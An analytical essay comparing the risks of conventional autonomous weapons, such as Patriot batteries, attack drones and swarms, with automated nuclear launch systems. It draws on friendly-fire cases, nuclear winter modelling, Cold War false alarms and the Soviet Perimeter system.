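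The most autonomous guns are active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at vehicles such as tanks. They have to act too fast for anyone to approve the shot. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 meters away. SIPRI found little information about harm to bystanders, although Israel's Trophy system reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza war. Some of these systems fire explosive charges that endanger anyone nearby, which is one reason the United States was slow to adopt them.

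### The Patriot shootdowns

Air defense missiles have a worse record. The American Patriot system, which combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers, can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, warned in 1992 that the army was relying too much on the automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

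The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Patriot computer misclassified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The software used very broad criteria, based on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The jet's identification system also failed to answer the battery's signal, probably because of a power fault. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery lacked its own communications link to headquarters.

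The second shootdown, 11 days later, came closer to an autonomous attack. After losing the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby to allow a second look at each target, but they left the control software in automatic mode. Radar interference then created the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare them, but because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot.

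Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what its errors are compared with. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by US units, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or 20,500 for every shootdown. The first figure matters to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly. Accident counts also leave out the people such a weapon saves. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon advisory panel that investigated, still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and none caused any damage.

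In another case of friendly fire, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in March 2026. The crews survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If the jet was responsible, the incident is weak evidence about automation.

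Humans made one of the deadliest errors involving an automated air defense system. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew believed it was a fighter descending to attack. A fully automatic system might not have fired.

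### What limits the damage

The simplest limit on the harm a conventional autonomous weapon can do is its ammunition. Each magazine on the South African gun could hold 137 rounds, so a full one would have held roughly seven to nine times as many shells as the gun fired in the burst that killed nine people. Firing the rest wouldn't necessarily have raised the death toll in proportion, because the first burst had already hit the crews standing in line. A missile battery carries fewer shots, but a single missile can destroy an airliner.

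The harm a weapon can do also depends on its range and target criteria. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, checks whether an object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. It ignores everything else. At sea it can also fire on fast attack boats, while the land-based version, the Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

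The last limit is that a turret stays in one place. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, imagines a self-targeting gun on the Antarctic sea ice, which threatens almost nobody until it gets wheels and can reach a research station. Drones can travel, so they rank higher than turrets even when they carry less ammunition.

### Have drones attacked people autonomously?

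The best-known possible case of an autonomous weapon attacking people involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. UN investigators reported that in Libya, around March 2020, Kargu-2 drones "hunted down" fighters of the Libyan National Army. Turkey denies using the drone autonomously there, though it seems to accept that the Kargu-2 can operate that way. In an essay for Brookings, Kallenborn calls the claim plausible but the facts murky. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the drones chose their own targets or how many people they killed.

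It is hard to tell whether a drone attacked autonomously, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the ground and may differ only in a software setting. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that drones capable in principle of full autonomy were reportedly used in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but that it was difficult to tell whether any of them had operated autonomously. Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 to find, identify and strike targets, but this doesn't prove that the swarm attacked without human approval.

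By 2026 small drones were causing most of the casualties on both sides in Ukraine. People still pilot most of these drones by radio or fiber-optic cable, but software increasingly takes over for the last part of the flight so that the drone can follow a target after jamming cuts the connection. A person has still chosen the target, and the machine completes the attack much as a guided missile does. The long-range Shahed drones that Iran and Russia use normally fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Neither type of drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon when used this way, but adding software that searches for targets would make either one autonomous.

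Human pilots still control drones largely because battlefields are confusing. A drone in combat has to tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy, ignore decoys and find the weak point of an armored vehicle. An autonomous weapon meant to kill civilians at random would be technically easier to build than one useful in battle, because it could target any moving person.

### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

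Kallenborn argues that a drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction if its drones are armed, move and choose targets without human control, and communicate and adjust to one another. A thousand drones that people steer separately are not a swarm in this sense, so most of the huge number of drones in Ukraine do not form such swarms.

Kallenborn finds that weapons of mass destruction differ from ordinary weapons in three ways. They do more harm, they raise moral objections because they can't spare civilians, and they kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Swarms don't meet the third criterion, since they carry ordinary bullets and explosives. They do meet the first, because a swarm has no natural maximum size and a large enough one could exceed whatever number of deaths counts as "mass."

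Very large swarms also pass the moral test because of their size. Nobody can supervise 10,000 drones individually, so the swarm would have to pick its own targets. Kallenborn doubted that software could do this lawfully in the near future. It would have to tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow, and then determine whether the person holding the rifle was a soldier, a farmer or a wounded fighter protected by the laws of war.

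The most convincing part of the case that conventional autonomous weapons could do mass harm is that autonomy makes the number of attackers depend on factories instead of recruits. A million rifles could also kill a million people, but each rifle needs someone to fire it. Stuart Russell, who helped create *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny killer drones, argued that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction automatically "because you can launch as many as you want."

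The argument about telling civilians from soldiers is weaker because it depends on a 2020 judgment about image recognition, and AI has improved enormously since then. But better recognition wouldn't necessarily make swarms safer. Kallenborn warns that a government could use them for genocide by programming them to look for visible ethnic features, and more accurate recognition would make them more useful for that.

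Kallenborn also concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and that there are far more ways to stop them, including jammers, nets, guns, lasers and other swarms. One inventory listed 537 counter-drone products. Kallenborn therefore thinks swarms would be a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Some of the evidence that swarms are easy to enlarge is also doubtful. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn points out that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But those were light shows, and drones that follow preplanned routes don't meet Kallenborn's own definition of a swarm.

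### The case against a global catastrophe

A weapon could count as a weapon of mass destruction and still be far from able to cause a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues ask whether swarms could kill at least one million people, in several regions of the world, within a few years. They conclude that this is unlikely in the near term, even though their threshold is much lower than the usual one for a global catastrophe.

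Cost is part of their reasoning. They discuss an estimate by physicist Anthony Aguirre, who assumed that a small killer drone could cost $100 and that half would succeed. Causing 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones, or $20 million, which Aguirre doubled to $40 million to cover delivery. For comparison, Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead and $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb, excluding the aircraft to carry it. On these figures, swarms are somewhat less cost-effective than nuclear weapons, but they don't require uranium or plutonium.

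The stronger objection concerned production. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defense information company, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 alone, but these were not weapons. Maas and colleagues accepted that an attack on a catastrophic scale might become possible if the whole civilian industry switched to killer drones, but they considered this unrealistic.

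The war in Ukraine has made this premise outdated. In March 2025 Ukraine's defense ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, up from more than 1.5 million in 2024. The planned purchase was 2,250 times the number of attack drones that Janes expected the whole world to buy in a decade. The comparison is inexact because Janes was counting mostly larger military aircraft, while the Ukrainian drones are closer to hobby models with explosives attached. But a killer swarm would use small, cheap drones, and one country at war can now obtain millions of them a year.

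### How many drones would it take?

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes:

drones needed = deaths ÷ (share of drones that hit someone × deaths per hit)

The table assumes that each successful drone kills one person, and it uses three success rates because the true rate is very uncertain. Aguirre's 50% seems high for a defended target. In Ukraine, jamming, nets and gunfire stop most attack drones, and many of those that get through hit vehicles or only wound people. An unprepared city would have fewer defenses, but its residents would go indoors once the attack began. The costs are based on $500 per drone, about the price of a simple attack drone in Ukraine, and the total is doubled to cover delivery, as in Aguirre's estimate.

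| Deaths | Drones at 50% success | Drones at 10% | Drones at 1% | Cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 1 million | 10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 million | 2 million | 10 million | 100 million | $10 billion |
| 5 billion | 10 billion | 50 billion | 500 billion | $50 trillion |

At a 10% success rate, killing a million people would take a little over two years of drone purchases at the level Ukraine planned for 2025. A large state could afford that, so the number of drones needed no longer rules out an attack at the threshold Maas and colleagues chose. Killing 5 billion people, the published estimate for a nuclear war, would take over 11,000 years of purchases at the same level. It would still take over 1,100 years if each drone that got through killed ten people.

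Delivery is now the greater obstacle. Small attack drones usually fly for about 15 minutes, so someone has to bring them close to their victims. If a shipping container held 1,000 drones ready for launch, an attack with 10 million drones would need 10,000 containers, and these would have to be spread over several regions for the attack to count as a global catastrophe. A government would struggle to hide the preparations, and the first attacks would alert the remaining targets. An attack with 200,000 drones would need 200 containers, which is much easier to imagine. Ukraine's purchases also don't show that anyone can get millions of drones to find victims by themselves.

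Maas and colleagues considered some ways around these limits. Drones could carry bigger explosives, but then the supply of explosives would limit them. They could also attack nuclear power plants or other critical infrastructure, or spread chemical or biological agents, but then most of the harm would come from something other than the drones. Swarms still seem unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, but that conclusion now depends on the difficulty of delivery, on defenses and on the lack of a motive. A state that wanted to kill millions of people and already had nuclear weapons would gain little from building a swarm.

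### Harm so far and harm at worst

Landmines, one of the oldest autonomous weapons, have done the most harm so far. Together with other explosives left over from wars, they still kill or injure thousands of people every year. No modern autonomous weapon has a documented toll close to that. The two Patriot shootdowns killed three people, and human decisions contributed to both. The number of people killed by drones acting autonomously is unknown. There is no well-documented case of a sentry gun killing someone autonomously, and automated nuclear launch has killed nobody.

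The worst cases fall in almost the opposite order. A sentry gun that malfunctioned in a crowd could kill dozens of people before it ran out of ammunition, and an air defense battery could kill several hundred by hitting an airliner. Kallenborn thinks a large swarm could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which together killed at least 200,000 people, but could not match most modern nuclear weapons. A government would have to spend years preparing for mass murder to kill a million people. These figures leave out deaths from any nuclear war that a conventional incident might start.

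## Why does nuclear autonomy rank so high?

Nuclear autonomy ranks high mainly because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people in the explosions and perhaps billions more through famine. Automated launch is also risky because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and warning systems have several times reported attacks that weren't happening. Scientists can estimate blast deaths reasonably well, but their famine estimates could be wrong by billions of lives, and nobody has measured how often a launch computer would make a mistake.

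### Deaths from the explosions

The estimate of 5 billion deaths dates from 2022 and comes from the worst of six imagined wars. Five of them are between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and weapons also hit China. The table gives each weapon's explosive power in kilotons (the Hiroshima bomb's was about 15). The last column gives the number of people who would have no food at the end of the second year if everyone else got just enough to survive.

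| War | Weapons | Kilotons each | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
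| US and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smallest of these wars would directly kill 27 million people, far more than any plausible attack by conventional autonomous weapons. Nuclear war should therefore rank above those weapons even if it causes no famine.

The largest war in the table may be too large. The biggest scenario in the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the table's largest war. The review also considers it more likely that a country would use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

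CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) is the notice for a Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the subject since the early 1980s. It describes the direct deaths in a nuclear war, from blast, burns and immediate radiation, as relatively easy to compute. They could reach hundreds of millions, about ten times the deaths from fallout. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people as the direct effects, but Toon considers those deaths hard to predict.

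### From soot to famine

Burning cities produce soot, and soot that rises high enough spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The 2022 estimate came from a chain of computer models. A climate model simulated soot entering the upper atmosphere during one week in May and calculated the changes in sunlight, temperature and rain. A crop model simulated the growth of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat in the altered climate, and a fishery model estimated the catch of wild ocean fish. The researchers then used national food statistics from 2010 to work out how many people each country could feed.

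With 5 million tonnes of soot, crops supplied on average 7% fewer calories over the first five years. Even that would be a bigger drop than any since UN records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, average temperatures over farmland fell by as much as 14.8°C, and crop production was down by about 90% three to four years after the war.

The number of people who starve depends heavily on what the survivors do. The figures in the table assume that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain normally fed to animals goes to people instead. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people with nothing to eat. But if people ate all the crops now grown for livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, the same harvests could feed everyone. Such cooperation is unlikely after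 a nuclear war, but the famine estimate still depends partly on political assumptions.

The models also omit some important effects that would lower the estimate. Farmers might switch to hardier crops or greenhouses, people might eat emergency foods such as seaweed, and people killed in the war would no longer need food. Other omissions make the estimate too low, including radioactive contamination, shortages of fuel and fertilizer, and damage from ultraviolet light. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found that 5 million tonnes of soot from an India–Pakistan war would thin the world's ozone layer by about 12%. According to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), a war of that size would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States,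 China and Russia, which is far fewer than the famine would cause, but in countries that had stayed out of the war.

In the worst case, between 1 billion and 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries covered by the 2022 estimate would still be alive after two years. Australia would do better than most because it relies on wheat, which might grow about as well there in a cooler climate. On these figures, a war between the United States and Russia would be a global catastrophe but would not cause human extinction, though a food model can't predict whether the survivors would rebuild.

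### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The biggest scientific dispute is about how high the soot would rise. Rain removes most soot from the lower atmosphere within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 km up at the poles and 20 km up at the equator, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot can also keep rising on its own, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Smoke from Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020.

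Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan each use fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The work came from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 km, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 km, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. The Los Alamos team and the earlier researchers therefore largely agree about what soot does at high altitude but disagree about how much gets there.

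Water vapor is one reason for the disagreement. As a plume rises and cools, the vapor in it condenses and releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. The Los Alamos fire simulation left out this effect. The National Academies report that condensation can raise a plume by several kilometers. In 2019 critics of the Los Alamos study pointed out that large wildfire clouds are moist. The Los Alamos team replied that such clouds are exceptional and that applying findings about them to burning cities needs more research. Calculations published in 2022 suggest that firestorm plumes can't reach the stratosphere without condensation. Condensation also produces rain, which washes some of the soot out of the rising plume, but how much it removes is still a major unknown.

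Another reason is the amount of fuel. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, studied the same kind of war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. When the fires burned 1 gram of material per square centimeter, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no effect on the average global climate. When they burned 16 grams, and 100 such fires started at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier work. The figure for a modern city is uncertain, and the evidence from past fires is mixed. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but burned only about a quarter of the area, perhaps because there was less fuel and hills shielded some buildings.

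Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories have an interest in keeping nuclear attack a credible option, since a country might hesitate to strike first if the soot would starve its own people. The pattern is real but has exceptions, since simulations at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found that dense fuel could send soot into the stratosphere, which supports the university scientists' central point.

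The National Academies didn't settle the dispute. Their committee ran no models of its own and excluded fallout from its review. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It found that the largest gaps in knowledge concern fires and human behavior, and it asked for a coordinated comparison of models. A United Nations scientific panel is expected to publish a study in 2027.

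Later modeling has looked at smaller amounts of soot. Estimates for a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc ranged from 20 million to 290 million tonnes, but most studies have used 150 million. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 to 24 million tonnes, around the low end of those estimates, in a Canadian climate model not previously used for this purpose. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes put about 2.6 times as much high in the stratosphere, because a thicker cloud heats up more and rises further. The smaller release produced a brief warming in the first summer. After 6 to 15 years, the world was still about 0.6°C cooler with the larger release and 0.2°C cooler with the smaller one.

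If little soot reaches the stratosphere, the largest war in the table might kill about 360 million people instead of more than 5 billion. This roughly 15-fold reduction matters mainly when comparing nuclear war with a hazard that could end humanity.

### Why nobody can take back a launch

A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take 10 to 15. Test missiles carry a device that lets officers destroy them if they go off course. By all public accounts, missiles on alert don't carry this device, partly because an enemy who learned the signal could use it to disarm the country during a war. Bomber crews, however, can take off during an alarm and turn back if it proves false.

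Suppose a computer fires a country's missiles because of a false alarm. The enemy's satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines within a minute or so, and its radars would later detect the missiles, so the checks that normally expose a false alarm would confirm an attack. The government that made the mistake could call to explain, but its enemy would have only minutes to decide whether to believe an explanation that a deliberate attacker might also give. If that enemy feared losing its own land-based missiles, it might launch them before the first warheads arrived. The country that made the mistake would then detect a real attack and might fire its remaining weapons.

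People could misread each other in the same way even if no computer were at fault. El Cronista's *Hay 72 minutos entre la explosión de 100 megatones y el comienzo* summarizes a scenario by the journalist Annie Jacobsen in which North Korea fires a missile at Washington. The United States answers with 82 warheads, whose path to North Korea crosses Russia. Russia mistakes them for an attack on itself, and a full nuclear exchange ends 72 minutes after the first launch. This imagined sequence is not evidence of what would happen, but it illustrates how little time there would be to correct a mistake.

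But escalation isn't inevitable. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait out an attack and still retaliate, so it has less reason to hurry. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power, and Pakistan didn't fire back. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, know of no war that began by accident, and they note that nuclear powers have spent vast sums to prevent one. These cases are reassuring about small accidents but less so about automated launch, because a machine built to retaliate against a large attack would presumably fire many missiles at once, which nobody would mistake for a single stray missile.

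Even if the enemy never retaliated, a mistaken launch on that scale could be a disaster for the country that made it. Opponents of first strikes call this "self-assured destruction" because they expect soot from the enemy's burning cities to damage the attacker's own harvests. The size of this danger is subject to the same dispute about soot.

### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no sign of missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

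The next year, a 46-cent computer chip failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other command posts. On June 3, 1980, their displays showed changing numbers of missiles, such as 2 and then 200, because the fault put 2s in place of zeros. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers differed between command posts and made no sense as an attack, and again the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

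On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a Soviet alarm that came from the sensors themselves. A satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. It had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Petrov thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, knew the satellites were new, and had no confirmation from ground radar, so he reported a malfunction to his superiors. Years later he put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50 and admitted that he had never been certain.

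The last case involved a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from an island off northern Norway on January 25, 1995, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, whose officers activated the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike. They tracked the rocket for several minutes until they saw it was heading away from Russia. Some specialists think later accounts exaggerate the danger, since a single rocket was a weak reason to start a war.

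Two of these alarms came from computer faults, one from a sensor that misread sunlight, and one from a message that did not reach its intended recipients. The people on duty held back, checking other instruments and asking whether the reported attack made sense.

They were also right to start by doubting the alarms. If a country suffered a real nuclear attack once in 1,000 years and a serious false alarm once in 10 years, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real, even if its warning system never missed an attack.

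### If a machine had decided

A simple calculation illustrates the danger of automating the response. If a machine had a 50% chance of firing at each of the four alarms, the chance of at least one launch would be

1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375

or about 94%. The result depends mostly on the 50%, which is an assumption and not a measurement.

| Chance of firing at each alarm | Chance of at least one launch in four alarms |
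|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.25% | 1% |

The calculation also assumes that the four outcomes are independent. They probably wouldn't be, because the same software would tend to make the same kind of mistake. In the extreme case, where a machine launches on all four alarms or on none, the chance of at least one launch would be only 50%. The alarms also occurred in two different countries. If only the United States had automated its launches, only the 1979 and 1980 alarms would have counted, and the chance would have been 75% with independent outcomes.

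An engineer could reply that nobody would build a launch system no better than a coin toss. The obvious improvement is to require confirmation from several different types of sensor, as American warning officers do when they compare infrared satellites with ground radar. A machine that took its data directly from the sensors and fired only if both types reported a large attack would probably have ignored all four alarms. The sensors reported nothing in 1979 and 1980, the radars detected nothing in 1983, and there was only a single rocket in 1995. If two sensors each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false report at a given moment, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of both giving false reports at once would be 1 in a million.

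This reply makes the 94% figure too pessimistic as a forecast, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. The faults of 1979 and 1980 were in the equipment that handled the sensors' reports, not in the sensors. A realistic exercise can include matching reports from satellites and radars, so a machine reading the combined data might mistake it for a confirmed attack even though no sensor had detected one. A hacker could try to fake matching reports too. Waiting for confirmation also takes time, because ground radar can't see a distant missile until it rises above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. A government that automates its launches to save time may not want to wait.

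A stricter rule also makes the machine more likely to miss a real attack, especially one that begins by destroying sensors. A dead-hand system like the Soviet Perimeter is meant to retaliate after such an attack, so its designers can't treat silence from a radar as proof that nothing has happened.

### Almost nothing to learn from

A machine learning system needs many examples to learn from, and there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack. The only nuclear weapons used in war were dropped from aircraft in 1945, before modern warning systems existed. The known false alarms are few, most of the records are secret, and the equipment involved is obsolete.

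Satellites regularly observe space launches and missile tests, so engineers have plenty of data for training software to recognize a rocket. They have no real examples for training it to decide whether a group of rockets is the start of a nuclear war. Simulated attacks can fill some of the gap, but they contain only what their designers thought of, and the designers probably wouldn't have anticipated a faulty 46-cent chip or sunlight on clouds, both of which have caused false alarms.

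Testing is as difficult as training. Giving the right answer for all four historical alarms would prove very little about a machine, because a coin toss would do the same one time in 16. To show with 95% confidence that a machine fires wrongly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms, its builders would need it to handle about 3,000 realistic and varied alarms without a mistake. At one serious alarm every ten years, collecting them would take 30,000 years.

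A nuclear launch computer would sit idle for decades, and if it failed in its first real use, there might be no chance to correct it. Automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, but those machines operate every day, so engineers can find and correct their failures. An enemy could also try to deceive a launch computer by feeding it false signals or corrupting its training data.

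Their paper describes two kinds of AI. Older systems follow human-written rules and often fail in situations the rules don't cover. Systems based on machine learning can behave in ways their designers didn't intend, and in 2019 the paper described them as too immature for nuclear operations without human control. This part of the argument has weakened since then, because a current general-purpose model can draw on a great deal of history and strategy, and might well infer, as Petrov did, that a real attack would be unlikely to start with only five missiles.

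People have never faced a real nuclear attack either, so they lack data too. But even a better model would still be hard to prove reliable enough, because builders could test it in millions of simulated crises and still not know how it would respond to one they hadn't imagined.

### Nuclear weapons that steer themselves

An autonomous delivery vehicle poses a different hazard from automated launch, since people can still decide whether to send it. The best-known example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean and attack a coast. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested one under nuclear power.

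A lost Poseidon might leave a reactor and a warhead on the seabed. That would be dangerous and expensive, but it would not necessarily cause a nuclear explosion. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered radioactive material without a nuclear blast. Someone who hijacked a Poseidon would still have to defeat whatever locks prevent the warhead from going off without authorization.

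If a single warhead did explode in a city, it would be one of the worst disasters in history. In the six wars in the first table, each weapon directly kills between about 80,000 and 510,000 people on average, and Poseidon's warhead is probably larger than any of those weapons. But 510,000 deaths is about one seven-hundredth of the direct toll of the largest war, so a single lost or hijacked vehicle ranks closer to a very large drone swarm than to an automated launch system that controls hundreds of missiles.

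A torpedo is also slower than a missile. Even at 100 km per hour, Poseidon would need 50 hours to travel 5,000 km, long enough for its owners to notice a problem and warn the target country. They might still be unable to stop it, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. A nuclear-armed drone aircraft would be easier to call back, but also easier for an enemy to jam or shoot down.

The gap between the two hazards could narrow if many vehicles shared one software flaw, if a state let them choose their own targets, or if an accidental explosion during a crisis looked like the start of an attack. Horowitz and colleagues consider this last kind of accident a possible route to escalation, and the harm would then depend on how the country that was hit responded.

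## How likely is a state to automate nuclear launch?

Most nuclear-armed governments will probably keep people in charge of launching their weapons, because leaders guard that power and most have safer ways to guarantee retaliation. But any one of the nine nuclear-armed countries could decide otherwise, and outsiders might not find out. No country has admitted to building a machine that can start a nuclear strike without a person's approval. The closest precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand," which automated almost everything except the final decision to launch, which it left to people.

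### How Perimeter worked

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. American missiles in West Germany could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and submarines could fire from near the coast. The Soviet military built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, so that it could still fire its surviving missiles if the leaders were dead.

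By most accounts Perimeter was normally dormant, and the high command had to switch it on during a crisis. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the next steps. Sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The bunker crew could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

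A person therefore had to switch Perimeter on, and another had to fire the command rockets. In between, a machine determined that the leaders were gone, and its finding replaced the order a leader would normally give. The crew was a weak safeguard because its members would have been underground, out of contact with Moscow, and dependent on the system for almost everything they knew about the attack. But Soviet planners considered and rejected a version with no crew, so they evidently thought the safeguard was worth having.

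The Soviet Union didn't need AI to leave the crew out of its nuclear launch system. A circuit that could transfer launch authority to an officer could have sent the signal to the rockets just as easily. The Soviet Union chose to keep people in the system, which is some evidence that better technology alone won't lead to automated launch.

Perimeter reacted to explosions, not warnings, so the false alarms of the Cold War could not have set it off. Some people who worked on it argued that it made war less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm instead of launching at once. Moscow kept it secret, so it can't have done much to deter the United States. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

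### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build its own dead hand. They wanted it to deter nuclear attacks on Washington, as Schwartz and Horowitz explain in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could shorten the time a president has to respond. An enemy might then hope to destroy American command posts and communications before anyone ordered retaliation, or a rushed president might make a terrible decision. If retaliation were certain, an enemy would gain nothing from such an attack. They suggested that AI could detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance, which would automate more of the process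 than Perimeter did.

Leaders do face time pressure, but new weapons may add less to it than the argument for automation implies. According to AI Frontiers, nuclear command systems traditionally gave leaders 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, and hypersonic glide weapons cut this to less than ten. The target country detects these weapons later because they maneuver around sensors and defenses, though they aren't much faster than ballistic missiles. Satellites can still see the heat of the rocket that launches them, so leaders lose time for confirmation more than they lose the first warning. A stealthy cruise missile or an underwater drone might give no warning at all, and a faster computer would then have nothing to react to. Only a system that waits for explosions, as Perimeter did, could respond to such an attack.

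A bigger objection is that the United States can already retaliate after a surprise attack. Its submarines, which are hard to find at sea, carry roughly half of its deployed warheads. If the president dies, command passes to a legal successor, and military aircraft can transmit launch orders after command posts on the ground are gone. In Britain, each prime minister handwrites letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters serve much the same purpose as Perimeter, but a commander can look for other evidence before opening one.

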